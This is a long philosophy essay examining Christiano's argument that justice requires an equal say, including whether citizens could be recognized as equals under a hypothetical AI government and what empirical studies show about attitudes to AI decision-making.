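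### Children, foreign residents and patients

Children seem to be a counterexample to the premise that people who exclude someone's judgment imply that her interests matter less. Hardly any parents think their daughter's interests matter less because she can't vote. But Christiano's argument is about adults, and there is a principled reason to treat childhood differently, because nearly everyone passes through it. A voting age can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, which is the period his principle of equal advancement covers.

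The boundary is harder to defend. Austria lets people vote in national elections at 16, while most countries set the age at 18. If a country can exclude a well-informed girl of 17 because most people her age lack judgment, Brennan can ask why it may not exclude an adult who knows less than she does. The best answer is probably that she only has to wait, whereas the adult might fail a test all his life. That answer doesn't cover adults with severe mental disabilities, whom Christiano's word "madman" brings to mind. Even their exclusion is disputed, since Britain abolished the common-law rule that a person's mental state could make him legally incapable of voting in 2006.

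For resident non-citizens, much depends on how long they stay. A student on a one-year visa has most of her interests elsewhere, so it is doubtful that she needs her judgment to count in the country where she is studying. A man who has worked there for 30 years plainly does. The citizens may tell him that they respect his judgment and care about his interests, but exclude him because he isn't a member. His case therefore tests the premise that people exclude others only out of disregard for their judgment or interests. But after 30 years the citizens' explanation is weak, since they decide who may become a member. If Christiano's argument works at all, the worker has much the same complaint as a disenfranchised citizen, and "fellow citizens" in the statement of the interest has to include everyone who shares the common world. New Zealand lets permanent residents vote in national elections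 after a year.

A patient's deference to her doctor challenges the premise that it is disrespectful to set aside someone's judgment. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund concedes that it would be stupid to vote on a life-and-death medical decision, and that it makes sense to defer to someone we have reason to think is an expert. A doctor doesn't treat his patient as if she were mad by prescribing pills she would never have chosen herself. Christiano calls going to a doctor a shortcut that saves the patient a lifetime of studying how her body works. He thinks voters take similar shortcuts when they rely on well-informed friends or opinion leaders, and that other people can raise the alarm when a shortcut fails. Both the patient and the voter keep the right to stop deferring.

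Suppose instead that the patient hears about the risks of an operation and refuses it, but the surgeon sedates her and operates anyway. The operation succeeds, and she lives ten years longer. The surgeon was right about the medicine and may have cared only about her interests, but she could still say that he had treated her like a child. This example supports Christiano better than the claim that excluding people ranks their interests lower, because the surgeon can value her interests fully and still wrong her by dismissing her judgment.

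But a patient who refuses an operation exercises authority only over herself, whereas a voter helps decide what happens to other people. As Kuljanin reports it, Brennan's principle is that ignorant or irrational citizens should not exercise authority over others, so it does not apply to the patient's refusal. Her case therefore supports a right to refuse treatment more clearly than it supports a share in making laws for her neighbours.

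## Whether people could be recognized as equals under an AI government

Anyone who claims that people could still be recognized as equals under an AI government has to say who would recognize them, which is harder when a computer program makes the decisions. If a woman moves her father into a care home without asking her sister, she has slighted her sister. If a program had moved him, the sister might be just as angry, but it would be harder to say who had slighted her. Under an AI government, the recognition could come from the AI system, the people who installed or maintain it, or the citizens themselves.

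### The AI system

A ticket machine charges a minister and a street sweeper the same fare without recognizing them as equals, since it doesn't regard people in any way. An AI government, by contrast, could listen to the sweeper's case against a new law, find a mistake in its draft and thank her for the correction. Stephen Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) distinguishes esteem for someone's merits from *recognition respect*, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding what to do. If recognition respect depends only on how a decision-maker weighs reasons, a machine might be capable of it. If it also requires an attitude, such as caring whether one has been fair, then it depends on whether AI systems have attitudes, which is unsettled.

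Even if they do, the interest Christiano describes is in standing among fellow citizens, and the system isn't a fellow citizen. Hegel argued in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* that a master gains little from his slave's recognition because he doesn't see the slave as someone whose opinion counts. A citizen might value the system's recognition more than the master values the slave's, but it wouldn't change what her neighbours thought of her. Similarly, a headmistress can't stop her pupils from shunning a classmate just by treating them all alike.

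This also helps the defender of AI government, because if a machine can't recognize people, it presumably can't insult them either. Christiano's complaint is that people in power knowingly set back the interests of those they exclude, and a system without attitudes would be more like a drought, which may ruin a farmer without slighting him. But unlike a drought, an AI government would be installed by people, and their decision to install it could still slight those it excludes.

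### The people who installed it

The installers decide that nobody's judgment about justice, including their own, will have any authority from now on. But they have already used their own judgment to settle what may be the most important political question their society will ever face. They decided what the system should aim at and when it was good enough to take over. Everyone, including the installers, will then live under a system that only the installers chose.

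The installers' position is also awkward to defend. If human judgment about justice is too poor to make laws, it is presumably too poor to choose a permanent lawmaker. The installers could answer that choosing a good lawmaker is easier than making good laws, as choosing a good pianist is easier than playing well. That may be true, but then other people could also choose, and the installers would need a reason for not asking them. A vote on whether to install the system would partly answer this complaint, though it would raise other questions about authority.

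If some people keep maintaining the system and can change its aims, everyone else has the familiar complaint against a ruling class. If nobody can change it, the complaint becomes harder to direct at anyone as time passes. After a century, everyone who installed the system will be dead, and no living person will have dismissed anyone's judgment. The insult may have faded by then, but that wouldn't show that people are recognized as equals, since a castaway alone on an island also suffers no insult and has nobody to recognize him.

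People seem to hold whoever deploys a machine responsible for what it does. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) reports that citizens hold public bodies to the same standard of responsibility whether an algorithm or an official has discriminated, but assign them more responsibility when they developed the algorithm themselves than when an outside firm did. A government could therefore avoid some of the blame by buying its system from a firm, though whoever bought it would still have decided to use it on everyone else.

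The people most likely to make such decisions also think better of AI than others do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2020 global survey in which 47 percent of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35 percent of manufacturing and service workers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes research which found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical of AI in welfare decisions. Installers who relied on their own confidence in AI could easily misjudge how the system looked to the people with most to lose from its mistakes. They would also have some reason to know this, so they could not easily claim afterwards to have overlooked it.

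### Citizens towards one another

If the system gives nobody a vote, nobody ranks below a neighbour who has one. A graduate and a cleaner both have no power over the law, so neither can infer that the other's interests matter more. But the system could still treat all adults like children. If a hotel locked every guest in at nine o'clock, they could all complain even though none was treated worse than another. Likewise, people without a vote could still object that the system dismisses their judgment, even though it doesn't rank their interests below anyone else's.

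Citizens could still treat one another as equals in much of their lives. They could be polite in shops, marry across classes and elect the officers of their unions and clubs. But they would have less occasion to take one another's views about the law seriously. In a democracy, a farmer who despises city people still has to reckon with their votes, which count as much as his. Under an AI government, his respect for them would depend on his goodwill. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes a related point in arguing that even a very sophisticated AI process should not replace voting. Voting, however crude, combines people's views in a way that makes their equality "concrete and transparent". Nothing similar happens when AI tools are used to read the collective will.

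A citizen under an AI government might find it easier to feel goodwill toward other citizens, since their opinions could no longer harm him. Some of the contempt between supporters of rival parties surely comes from the power they have over one another. But he could feel this goodwill without taking their opinions seriously, just as a father can smile at his small daughter's views on taxation because they don't affect him.

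AI might also help citizens to understand one another. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experience of a policy issue, and an interactive display shows these experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomized experiment with 181 participants, using the display increased trust, understanding of other people's perspectives and the sense that the decisions were legitimate, even though all the participants met decisions that went against their stated preferences. This result is encouraging because a society without elections would have few other occasions for this kind of listening. Still, people can be moved by what someone has been through without thinking that she should have a say in what to do about it, just as some wealthy Victorians were moved by Dickens's poor characters but did not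 want poor people to have the vote.

### Substitutes for a vote

Besides sympathy, the most obvious thing an AI government could offer its citizens is equal legal rights. These show some respect for people's judgment as well as concern for their welfare, because freedom of religion or the right to refuse an operation lets a person act on her own view of what is good, even when the government thinks she is wrong. But these rights cover only her own life, not the laws she shares with everyone else. If she believes that prisons are cruel, her rights let her say so without giving her any part in deciding whether the government imprisons people.

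Giving someone reasons for a decision assumes that they can follow them, which is why a vet explains an operation to the owner and not to the dog. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how reasons affect whether people see decisions as fair. They asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge fictional decisions about an asylum seeker's request to move nearer to his sister, a child's daycare place and a student's application for a master's course. Some participants judged decisions made by an official, and others judged decisions made by an automated system. Some read only the outcome, while others also read that the decision followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, or the criteria with an explanation of how they applied to the person. Overall, people rated the automated decisions as less fair. Explanations about the individual case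 raised the ratings of both officials and machines, but raised those of machines more, so the gap narrowed and in some cases effectively closed.

Some of these explanations told the applicant what would have had to be different for her to succeed. This helps her satisfy the rule, but it doesn't tell her whether the rule is just. The participants were judging how an agency applied its rules, whereas an AI government would also make the rules, so it would owe people reasons for thinking them just. Even then, giving good reasons for a law would mainly show respect for a citizen's ability to understand it, as when parents explain a bedtime to a child. It would show respect for her judgment only if her finding the reasons bad could have some effect.

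Consultation could let a night-shift worker raise objections, but the respect it shows her depends on what the system asks and what it does with her answers. If it asks how night shifts affect her health, it treats her as a source of information about her welfare. If it asks whether a law is fair to night-shift workers, and will change the law when she makes a good argument, it also shows some respect for her judgment. A scientist shows a colleague the same kind of respect by inviting her to criticize a draft, but the colleague can publish her own paper if the scientist ignores her. The citizen can do nothing more if the system rejects her argument.

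A system that predicted how each person would vote and followed the count would seem to go further than the others toward recognizing people as equals, because it would have to follow their judgment even when its own estimates implied that they were mistaken about their welfare. But even if the models that Lazar and Manuali discuss as stand-ins for voters always predicted a citizen's vote correctly, the system would treat her judgment as a fact about her, like her blood group, that it could look up without involving her. A wife would have good reason to be furious if her husband secretly filled in her ballot, even if he filled it in exactly as she would have done. The philosopher P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), contrasted the attitudes of people who argue with, resent and forgive one another with an *objective attitude*, in which one sees a person as something to manage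 or treat. Predicting a person's vote seems closer to the objective attitude.

She would have no such reason if she had asked him to do it and could take the ballot back. Likewise, using a model to stand in for a citizen would be much more respectful of her if she had appointed it and could correct it. But if the government had to follow her corrections, she would in effect have her vote back.

### Speaking when it is too late

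People may value a chance to speak even when it can't change anything. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) by having an experimenter set students' performance goals for a task. One group could give their opinions before the experimenter set the goal. A second group could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to affect the decision, and a third could not speak at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Ratings of how much control the students had over the decision explained some but not all of the increase in perceived fairness from speaking.

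The remainder suggests that people take an invitation to speak as a sign of their own standing. But the students had little at stake and presumably did not expect to have as much power as the experimenter. A citizen might react differently if she learned that the state would hear her views on a new criminal code only after it had come into force.

Later experiments support the general finding but qualify it. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments that compared speaking before a leader's decision with speaking after it. Speaking afterwards led to more negative emotion and more willingness to withdraw only when the leader was highly confident. People might well see an AI government that nobody can overrule as highly confident. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers* reports an economic experiment in which subordinates who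 could state their opinion before a decision treated the authority more kindly afterwards, whatever it had decided.

Giving people a voice can work better than giving them a vote. In *The Impact Of Procedural And Distributive Justice On Satisfaction And Manufacturing Performance*, Lindquist and Rausch (2021) replicated a 1995 experiment by Lindquist on participation at work. Participants who had only a voice performed better than those who had only a vote and those who had no input. The results also supported the original finding that people may see a vote as pseudo-participation. This is a problem for anyone who defends the vote because of how it makes people feel, since many might feel more respected after an hour's conversation with an attentive machine than after marking a ballot.

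### How people judge AI decision-makers

Most research on AI decision-makers is about fairness, trust or control rather than respect, so it bears on Christiano's third interest only indirectly. The closest evidence comes from a study of hiring, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), which asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether applicants had options such as appealing to a human or asking for a human evaluation from the start.

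The right to appeal raised the chance that someone would choose a system by about 16 percentage points, and the option of a human evaluation from the start raised it by about 13. Neither effect changed much as the rate of wrongful rejections went from 10 to 30 percent. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, the right to appeal should have mattered more to them when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues take the stable effects as consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. Christiano could welcome the result, because if people do value procedure this way, better decisions would not fully make up for losing a say.

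The result has other possible explanations. Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so every applicant had a practical reason to want an appeal, and the description did not specify how well appeals worked. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent also raised the chance of choosing a system by about 29 points, roughly as much as involving a human in the decision did. An instrumentalist could reasonably say that people might give up human involvement if they were offered a much more accurate machine.

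In government, people seem to notice a loss of control even when they like the results. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analysed the answers of 1,198 people in Britain who read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, as they do now, while others had AI doing it and explained the advantages. The AI descriptions raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. They also raised the feeling of losing control over government by 0.36 points, from an average of 4.14 on a seven-point scale.

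Other participants read about the same benefits together with a risk. When the description added that people might not be able to contest the AI's decisions, the average feeling of lost control rose to 5.36. When it added that the state might come to depend on AI and lose its human expertise, the average was 5.43, and 81.6 percent of people felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4 percent for officials. Both risks resemble the test case, where nobody can overrule or remove the system. The comparison is somewhat biased against AI because no version of the experiment described how hard it can be to contest an official's decision.

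That omission may matter, because people's opinion of a machine depends partly on which human failings they have in mind when asked. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. People who first thought about AI became more critical of human recruiters, while those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters became less worried about discrimination by AI.

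Support for handing political decisions to AI varies similarly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, in which 25 percent favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2024 study, more than 60 percent approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. Support for an "AI mayor" in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, fell in later elections.

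Growing familiarity with AI has not obviously made people more willing to accept it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey about decisions such as granting loans, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing prisoners, and found less acceptance of AI in the later wave. A German experiment from 2020, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also reviews, found that people thought AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently judged fully autonomous decisions illegitimate. On this evidence, a majority would probably object to an AI government today, though a substantial minority might not.

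### Feeling respected and being respected

Even if everybody felt respected under an AI government, they might not be. A ruler who knew about Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment could make all his decisions in private and then hold hearings for show. People would probably rate this as fairer than having no hearings, but he would be treating their judgment with contempt. An AI government could do the same on a much larger scale, by giving every citizen a patient listener that remembered everything she had said but had no influence on the law.

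The chance to speak can also give people a false idea of their power. In some experiments, giving everyone a voice before a competition made people more confident of winning, though they couldn't all win. That confidence explained only part of why they found the procedure fairer, but a government could still rely on it. People can also make the opposite mistake and feel slighted by a fair decision only because it went against them.

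The evidence can still help with claims that are partly about what people believe. If Estlund's test for what unequal votes convey also applies to a system that gives nobody a vote, researchers could ask people why they think the installers chose it and what they think the choice implies about citizens' judgment. Ratings of fairness and trust don't measure this. Brennan hopes that people could stop connecting political power with dignity. The job seekers' attachment to appeals suggests that this may be harder than he thinks, at least if the connection resembles their wish for some recourse against a machine.

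*Fair governance with humans and machines* gives two further reasons to care whether people think a procedure is fair. Democratic governments ought to respond in some way to what citizens want from a procedure, and people who think a procedure is unfair may be less willing to obey the law. The AI government in the test case would not have to respond to what citizens want, but it would need them to comply, so it would have a practical reason to make them feel respected whether or not it respected them.

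The people in these studies mostly judged single decisions in societies where an elected government could still stop using the machine. Nobody has surveyed people who have spent their whole lives under an AI government. If such people said they felt respected, their answers would be hard to interpret, because they would never have known fellow citizens who needed their agreement.

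## How the three interests combine into a claim to an equal say

Christiano combines the three interests with his claims about disagreement and bias in a single argument for an equal vote, rather than arguing from each interest separately. He uses the interests at two points in that argument. A critic who rejects one step may still have to accept what the other steps support, which could be less than an equal vote but more than good treatment.

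### The derivation

Mladenović quotes Christiano's own statement of the argument, which packs everything into one long paragraph. Split into premises, with some reasons added from elsewhere in his work, it goes roughly like this:

1. Justice requires society to advance everyone's interests equally.
2. People in a common world live under the same laws and have roughly equal stakes in them.
3. They disagree about what equal advancement requires, and their judgments about it are fallible and biased towards their own interests.
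4. Given these facts, each person has fundamental interests in correcting for other people's bias, in being at home in the shared world and in being recognized as an equal.
5. It seriously sets back these interests if a person cannot see that her society treats her as an equal. So society must advance everyone's interests equally in a way that people can see.
6. Because people disagree so much, they cannot see this in the content of most laws. They have to see it in how society makes the laws.
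7. The same three interests give each person a claim that others respect her judgment when they make the laws.
8. A way of making laws visibly respects everyone's judgment equally only if it gives each person an equal say.
9. So justice requires an equal say for each person.

Christiano introduces the interests in step 4 and uses them in steps 5 and 7. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020), a short article in *Philosophia*, describes these uses as two interlocking claims. One is that having a right to judge for themselves advances people's interests, and the other is that those interests require a publicly accessible way of deciding.

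One of the two claims supports having an equal say, and the other supports being able to see that one is treated fairly. A customer in a bakery with numbered tickets can see that the staff serve everyone in turn, but she has no say in how they run the shop. If officials count ballots fairly but in secret, a voter has an equal say but cannot see that she has it. Christiano's argument needs both uses of the interests because a person can have either of these things without the other.

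### Seeing that one is treated as an equal

In a passage that Mladenović quotes, Christiano says that when a dominant group denies other adults the right to see that it treats them as equals, those adults suffer "a disastrous loss of moral standing". Recognition in his sense has to be public, so being able to see equal treatment is part of the interest in recognition. It is arguably part of the interest in being at home too, since someone who can't tell whether her society cares about her has failed to make sense of something important in it. Being able to see equal treatment is only a means to correcting bias, because it helps people tell when officials have overlooked them and so when to complain.

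The passage is about people who have something withheld from them by someone else. But a tax code can be so complicated that even the finance minister can't tell whether it treats everyone fairly. Taxpayers then can't see that they are being treated equally, but nobody has insulted them. The interest in recognition therefore strongly supports step 5 only where someone could have made the treatment visible and chose not to. In other cases, strong support has to come from the other two interests.

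Christiano used to think that a society was democratic if citizens chose its aims and experts pursued them, whether or not citizens could tell. In his 2015 replies, he accepts the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija's criticism that this is an unattractive picture. He now thinks citizens also need reasonable confidence that the experts are pursuing their aims, and some way to respond when they lose it. He had resisted this because he thought citizens would have to know what the experts know. She persuaded him that experts who compete and have overlapping knowledge can alert citizens to problems, for example when a party relies on science that other scientists consider seriously deficient.

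This makes his theory more plausible, but it also shows that people can get some of the assurance they need from watchdogs and rival experts rather than from their votes. If step 5 were the whole argument, an unelected ruler might satisfy it by submitting to enough scrutiny. Christiano needs the second use of the interests to explain why people should help make decisions as well as scrutinize them.

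### From a hearing to a vote

The least demanding of several ways to respect someone's judgment is to give her a *hearing*. Before a council closes a swimming pool, for example, it might hear from a man who needs the pool for his physiotherapy. The hearing mainly serves the interest in correcting for bias, and a letter from his doctor might inform the council just as well. The interest in recognition adds a smaller reason to hear him, because refusing to hear a competent adult about his own life slights him, whatever the council already knows.

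*Discussion* requires more of other citizens. They have to answer what a citizen says, and he can question their aims as well as report how a policy affects him. Christiano thinks the citizen should also be free to use his own reasons. The philosopher Joshua Cohen argues that citizens should defend laws only with reasons that others share, and Christiano objects that this requirement could excuse people from listening to anyone who challenges conventional morality. A woman may oppose stem cell research because she believes that a fertilized egg is a person. If her fellow citizens won't listen until she finds a reason they already accept, they are not treating her as an equal in the discussion. Recognition is the main interest at this stage, and taking part in discussion is part of being recognized, because people can't take her judgment seriously while refusing to hear her reasons for it.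 Discussion is also a means of correcting bias.

An equal say in the decision is harder to justify than an equal say in the discussion, since people can listen to someone, answer all her points and then decide without her. Women in the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden could argue about politics with anyone they liked, and from 1971 they could vote in national elections. But the canton's men kept the vote on its own laws to themselves until a federal court overruled them in 1990. All three interests help to explain what was wrong. A vote would have given the women a means of making the men act on what they heard. If being at home requires people to shape their world, as one reading holds, then that interest includes a share in the decision. And recognizing the women as equals would have meant deciding with them, but the men treated them at best as advisers.

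The stem cell case shows why discussion may not be enough to serve the interest in being at home. If the research goes ahead, the woman has to support a society that in her view kills people. If the state bans it, the father of a sick child has to support a society that in his view lets people suffer because of a mistake about eggs. Christiano thinks they would have the same kind of complaint. They may keep disagreeing however long they talk, so they need a way to decide that doesn't favour either in advance.

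Estlund denies that the two sides always have the same complaint. In an example he takes from Christiano, Julie wants a law that jobs must go strictly to the best-qualified applicants. If it passes, the state threatens employers with punishment. If it fails, Julie must put up with hiring she thinks is wrong, but the state isn't coercing her. Estlund's distinction may be a reason to pass fewer laws, but it seems less relevant to who should vote on them, because over a lifetime most people will be on both sides.

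This does not yet show that everyone's part should be equal. To protect herself against bias, a person needs only enough voting power to make others take notice. The interest in being at home supports equality only if equal votes are the fairest way to distribute the chance of living under congenial laws. The case for equality therefore rests mainly on the interest in recognition, which supports equal votes on the ground that having one is part of being recognized as an equal.

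### Effects and intrinsic justice

Christiano calls democracy intrinsically just, but some of his premises are about what happens to people who lack power, which sounds like an argument from consequences. In Ten's summary, for instance, having less political power leads to a setback in a person's fundamental interests.

Christiano argues that people have a reason to value democracy that doesn't depend on the ends they pursue through it. One citizen may vote for higher pensions and another for lower taxes, each thinking the other's policy unjust. Neither can defend democracy to the other by pointing to the laws it will produce, but both can value it for treating them as equals while they disagree. Christiano calls democracy intrinsically just in the sense that its justice doesn't depend on contested claims about which laws are good. He can still appeal to how exclusion affects the people excluded.

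A weakness of this position is that something other than an equal say might produce some of the effects. For example, someone might think a trial unjust in itself if the defendant can't question witnesses, but also support the right to do so partly because it prevents mistakes. A perfect lie detector would remove the second reason, even if the first still held. Similarly, another way of correcting for bias might produce one of the effects that Christiano's argument relies on. Christiano can't dismiss this substitute merely because democracy has intrinsic value. He has to show that the substitute would fail, or else rely on the interests that partly consist in having a say.

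In *The Principle of Public Equality*, Cerovac argues that Christiano's case for democracy already depends on results, and that when several procedures are fair, the one with the best outcomes should count as legitimate. Christiano replies that Cerovac has misidentified the good his argument depends on. For example, he defends representation over direct democracy because it gives people more control over their society, not mainly because it makes them better off.

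### One way or many

Mladenović's main criticism of the derivation concerns Christiano's claim that democracy is the unique public realization of equality. The claim could mean that democracy differs from every other way of making political decisions because it publicly treats people as equals, or that only democracy can advance people's interests equally in a way they can see. Mladenović thinks most of the book supports the first reading. He warns that the second is open to counterexamples because public equality could conceivably take many forms, much as money has taken the form of shells, coins and banknotes. Arneson's just autocracy might be one form and Estlund's extra votes for the educated another. Mladenović calls the resulting list a "wild disjunction", and democracy isn't unique if even one item on it is possible.

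Christiano accepts the first reading, which limits his claim to "collectively binding decisions" that people make amid pervasive disagreement. He replies to Arneson that citizens would infer that the autocracy was ignoring the interests of those it excludes. He thinks this reply also works against giving some citizens extra votes, because no standard of competence can be public when people disagree about it along partisan lines.

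This answers Mladenović but narrows the claim. If "collectively" describes how people decide, the claim applies only to comparisons between ways for citizens to decide together, and AI government is not one of them. If it describes whom the decision binds, the claim also applies to AI government, because its laws bind everyone. Christiano presumably intends the wider meaning, since he uses the claim against an autocrat who decides alone. But then he has to show that the inference about excluded people's interests still holds when nobody is included.

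### Enough of a say or an equal one

Most of the political inequalities that people find outrageous leave someone with very little power. *Having Enough of a Say* (2025) argues that we can condemn these inequalities without believing in political equality. On this view, which the article calls *political sufficiency*, the women of Appenzell had a grievance because they didn't have enough of a say, even if having enough doesn't require an equal say.

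The two views can differ about a country where retired judges have eleven votes each and everyone else has ten. The judges would be too few to decide much, and other citizens would have nearly as much protection against bias as they would with equal votes. A believer in sufficiency could accept this arrangement, but Christiano would object because he thinks that any official inequality of power implies "a public favoring of some persons' interests over others". He allows that one person may recognize another as wiser about justice and follow her advice, but he thinks that citizens have no shared standard for identifying such people. Each citizen must therefore choose whom to listen to, while all keep equal power.

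The judges' extra vote might honour their experience without ranking their interests higher, as Estlund's objection about the message of unequal votes suggests. But equality has an advantage over sufficiency because people can check it. Anyone can count votes, whereas people will disagree about how much of a say is enough, and those who already have most of the power will probably decide that everyone else needs only a little. This kind of bias led Christiano to look for a visible measure. It is a reason to adopt equal votes as a rule, although it doesn't show that each small departure from the rule wrongs someone.

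Other philosophers who accept that people have equal moral standing disagree about what follows for votes. Li (2022), in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, tries to derive equal votes from that standing. He disagrees with Estlund and Ronald Dworkin, who defend equal votes on other grounds, and with Steven Wall, who in Li's account proposes plural voting like Mill's and considers it consistent with equal standing. Ten also does not rule out some versions of Mill's scheme. He thinks their purpose should be to bring more points of view into the assembly and improve debate, and that whether they would reduce injustice is an empirical question.

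### Estlund's coin

A coin flip raises the opposite problem, because it gives everyone an equal say but too small a one. Estlund thinks it is the purest case of a fair procedure. People who agree on the best policy can adopt it. If they don't agree on that, they may agree on who would choose best and put that person in charge. If they can't agree on a person either, they may agree to satisfy as many preferences as possible and hold a vote. If they dispute even that, they can still choose at random, which favours nobody's views. Estlund argues that if a coin flip is at least as fair as a vote, the advantage of a vote must come from something besides fairness. He isn't recommending coin flips for politics.

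Christiano objects that somebody has to decide which options the coin chooses between. Ignoring people's preferences completely would mean choosing at random from every possible law, which he finds perverse. Estlund answers that officials could draw up the list of options arbitrarily from proposals in the newspapers. Christiano also suggests that a fair procedure ignores only people's irrelevant features, and that what they want and think is relevant. Estlund replies that this is a standard for good outcomes, not for fair procedures.

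Christiano's better-known reply is that equality means equality at the highest level available. To see what this implies for voting, suppose five people have to choose between two options. Each person's power is the chance that her vote will decide the result, assuming each of the other four is equally likely to favour either option.

| Method | First person's power | Power of each of the other four |
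|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 |
| One vote each | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Three votes for the first person, one for each of the others | 87.5% | 12.5% |

With one vote each, a person decides the result when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5 percent. This is better for everyone than the coin. Christiano also accepts that an unequal distribution can be more just than an equal one if everybody has more under it, a view he calls *Paretian egalitarianism*. That view doesn't justify the extra votes in the last row, because they leave four of the five people with less power. No distribution of extra votes could raise everyone's power above 37.5 percent, since majority rule with equal votes maximizes the average.

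Christiano means more by power than the chance of casting the deciding vote, since he defends representation as a way to give everyone more control. A defender of extra votes for graduates could argue similarly that better-informed decisions give everyone more control. Christiano would answer that representatives and experts should pursue aims that citizens have chosen with equal power, whereas extra votes would give graduates more power over the choice of aims.

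Estlund illustrates a further objection with his example of three friends at the cinema. Some goods are *positional*, meaning that people care how much they have compared with others, not in total. If votes are like this, wanting equal power and wanting more power are separate aims. Estlund concludes that Christiano can rule out deciding by coin flip only by adding the aim of more power. This seems right, but Christiano has a reason for adding it. The result of a coin flip doesn't depend on people's judgments, so it does nothing for their interests in correcting bias and being at home.

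The same reply is less decisive against an AI government. It would leave everyone with no power, as the coin does, but it could respond to people's needs. In the test case, it would also advance their interests more equally. If it left everyone better off as well, Paretian egalitarianism about well-being would seem to favour it, while Paretian egalitarianism about power would favour democracy. Christiano says that democracy exists to distribute power, but this doesn't explain why power should come before well-being when the two conflict.

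### Two-stage plural voting

*Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* offers a different objection to the last step of the derivation. It argues that unequal votes can satisfy both publicity and the equal advancement of interests under a two-stage system of plural voting. If so, public equality doesn't require an equal right to judge for oneself.

A simple scheme illustrates how this might be possible, though the article's scheme may differ. A country has 1,000 voters. In the first stage, they have one vote each, and they decide by 600 to 400 to give two extra votes to anyone who passes a test of political knowledge. Three hundred people pass. In the second stage, which covers all ordinary laws, these 300 have 900 of the 1,600 votes, so they can pass any law they agree on.

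The scheme is public, because anyone can read the test and check both counts. It also has some claim to treat people as equals, because its purpose is to produce laws that advance everyone's interests equally, and all 1,000 voters had an equal say in deciding whether it would do so. This makes it harder to reject than Mill's proposal. Christiano objected to plural voting because standards of competence are partisan, but democracies routinely settle partisan questions by voting. If a majority may decide how much tax people owe, it isn't obvious why it shouldn't be allowed to decide what a good voter needs to know.

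Christiano would say that a majority can't legitimately vote to undermine public equality. In his 2011 reply to critics, he imagines a legislature that forbids one innocent citizen to vote in an election or two. He thinks that even a violation this small can justify overturning a democratic decision if it is clear. But extra votes violate public equality only if public equality requires equal votes, which is what the two-stage scheme calls into question. To avoid arguing in a circle, he has to go back to the interests and show that the scheme damages them.

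He could make a good case for this. The 700 who failed the test can't stop the 300 who passed from making laws that suit people who pass tests. Their first-stage vote helped shape the constitution, but it doesn't protect them if the 300 misjudge their situation in the second stage. As for recognition, their fellow citizens have publicly decided that their judgment should count a third as much. The 400 who voted against the scheme can complain of an insult, though people who voted for it and then failed the test hardly can.

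*Second‐Order Political Equality and the Limits of Civic Accountability* (2026) suggests another complaint. It criticizes the philosopher Michele Giavazzi's case for competence limits on voting because such limits favour one view of what voting is for over other reasonable views. A knowledge test makes sense if the purpose of voting is to judge policies, but it makes less sense to a citizen who votes to stand up for her village. In the first stage, the majority would impose its own view of voting on her.

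Much also depends on whether the voters can repeat the first stage. If they can abolish the extra votes at any time by an equal vote, they keep the final say, and the arrangement is close to electing representatives, which Christiano accepts. If they can't, people who come of age later will live under the scheme without ever having had an equal vote on it. A referendum to install an AI government would be similar, since people would vote as equals in the first stage and not vote at all in the second.

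### If one interest drops out

The derivation treats the three interests as a group, but the interests in correcting bias and being at home don't depend on the interest in recognition. If nobody cared about recognition, people would still want protection from lawmakers who misjudged them, and would still want their world to make sense. These two interests could support a hearing, a part in discussion and enough voting power to matter, but they would give only weak support for making each person's say equal.

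The interest in recognition is less independent, because part of Christiano's reason for thinking that exclusion is insulting is that those in power know it sets back people's other interests. If some arrangement fully protected those interests without giving people a say, that reason would disappear. The complaint that others had dismissed a competent adult's judgment would remain, but it is clearer when a surgeon operates on someone against her will than when others make a law for everyone.

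Showing that AI government corrects for bias would remove one reason for the vote and weaken another. It would leave the interest in being at home largely unaffected, and a defender of AI government would still have to explain why dismissing everyone's judgment is not an insult.

### Learning the truth through discussion

Ten lists a fourth interest, in truth, which Christiano uses especially in his case for liberal rights such as freedom of expression. People acquire true beliefs by trial and error. They form a view, hear what others think of it and reconsider. This process develops their abilities as well as their opinions.

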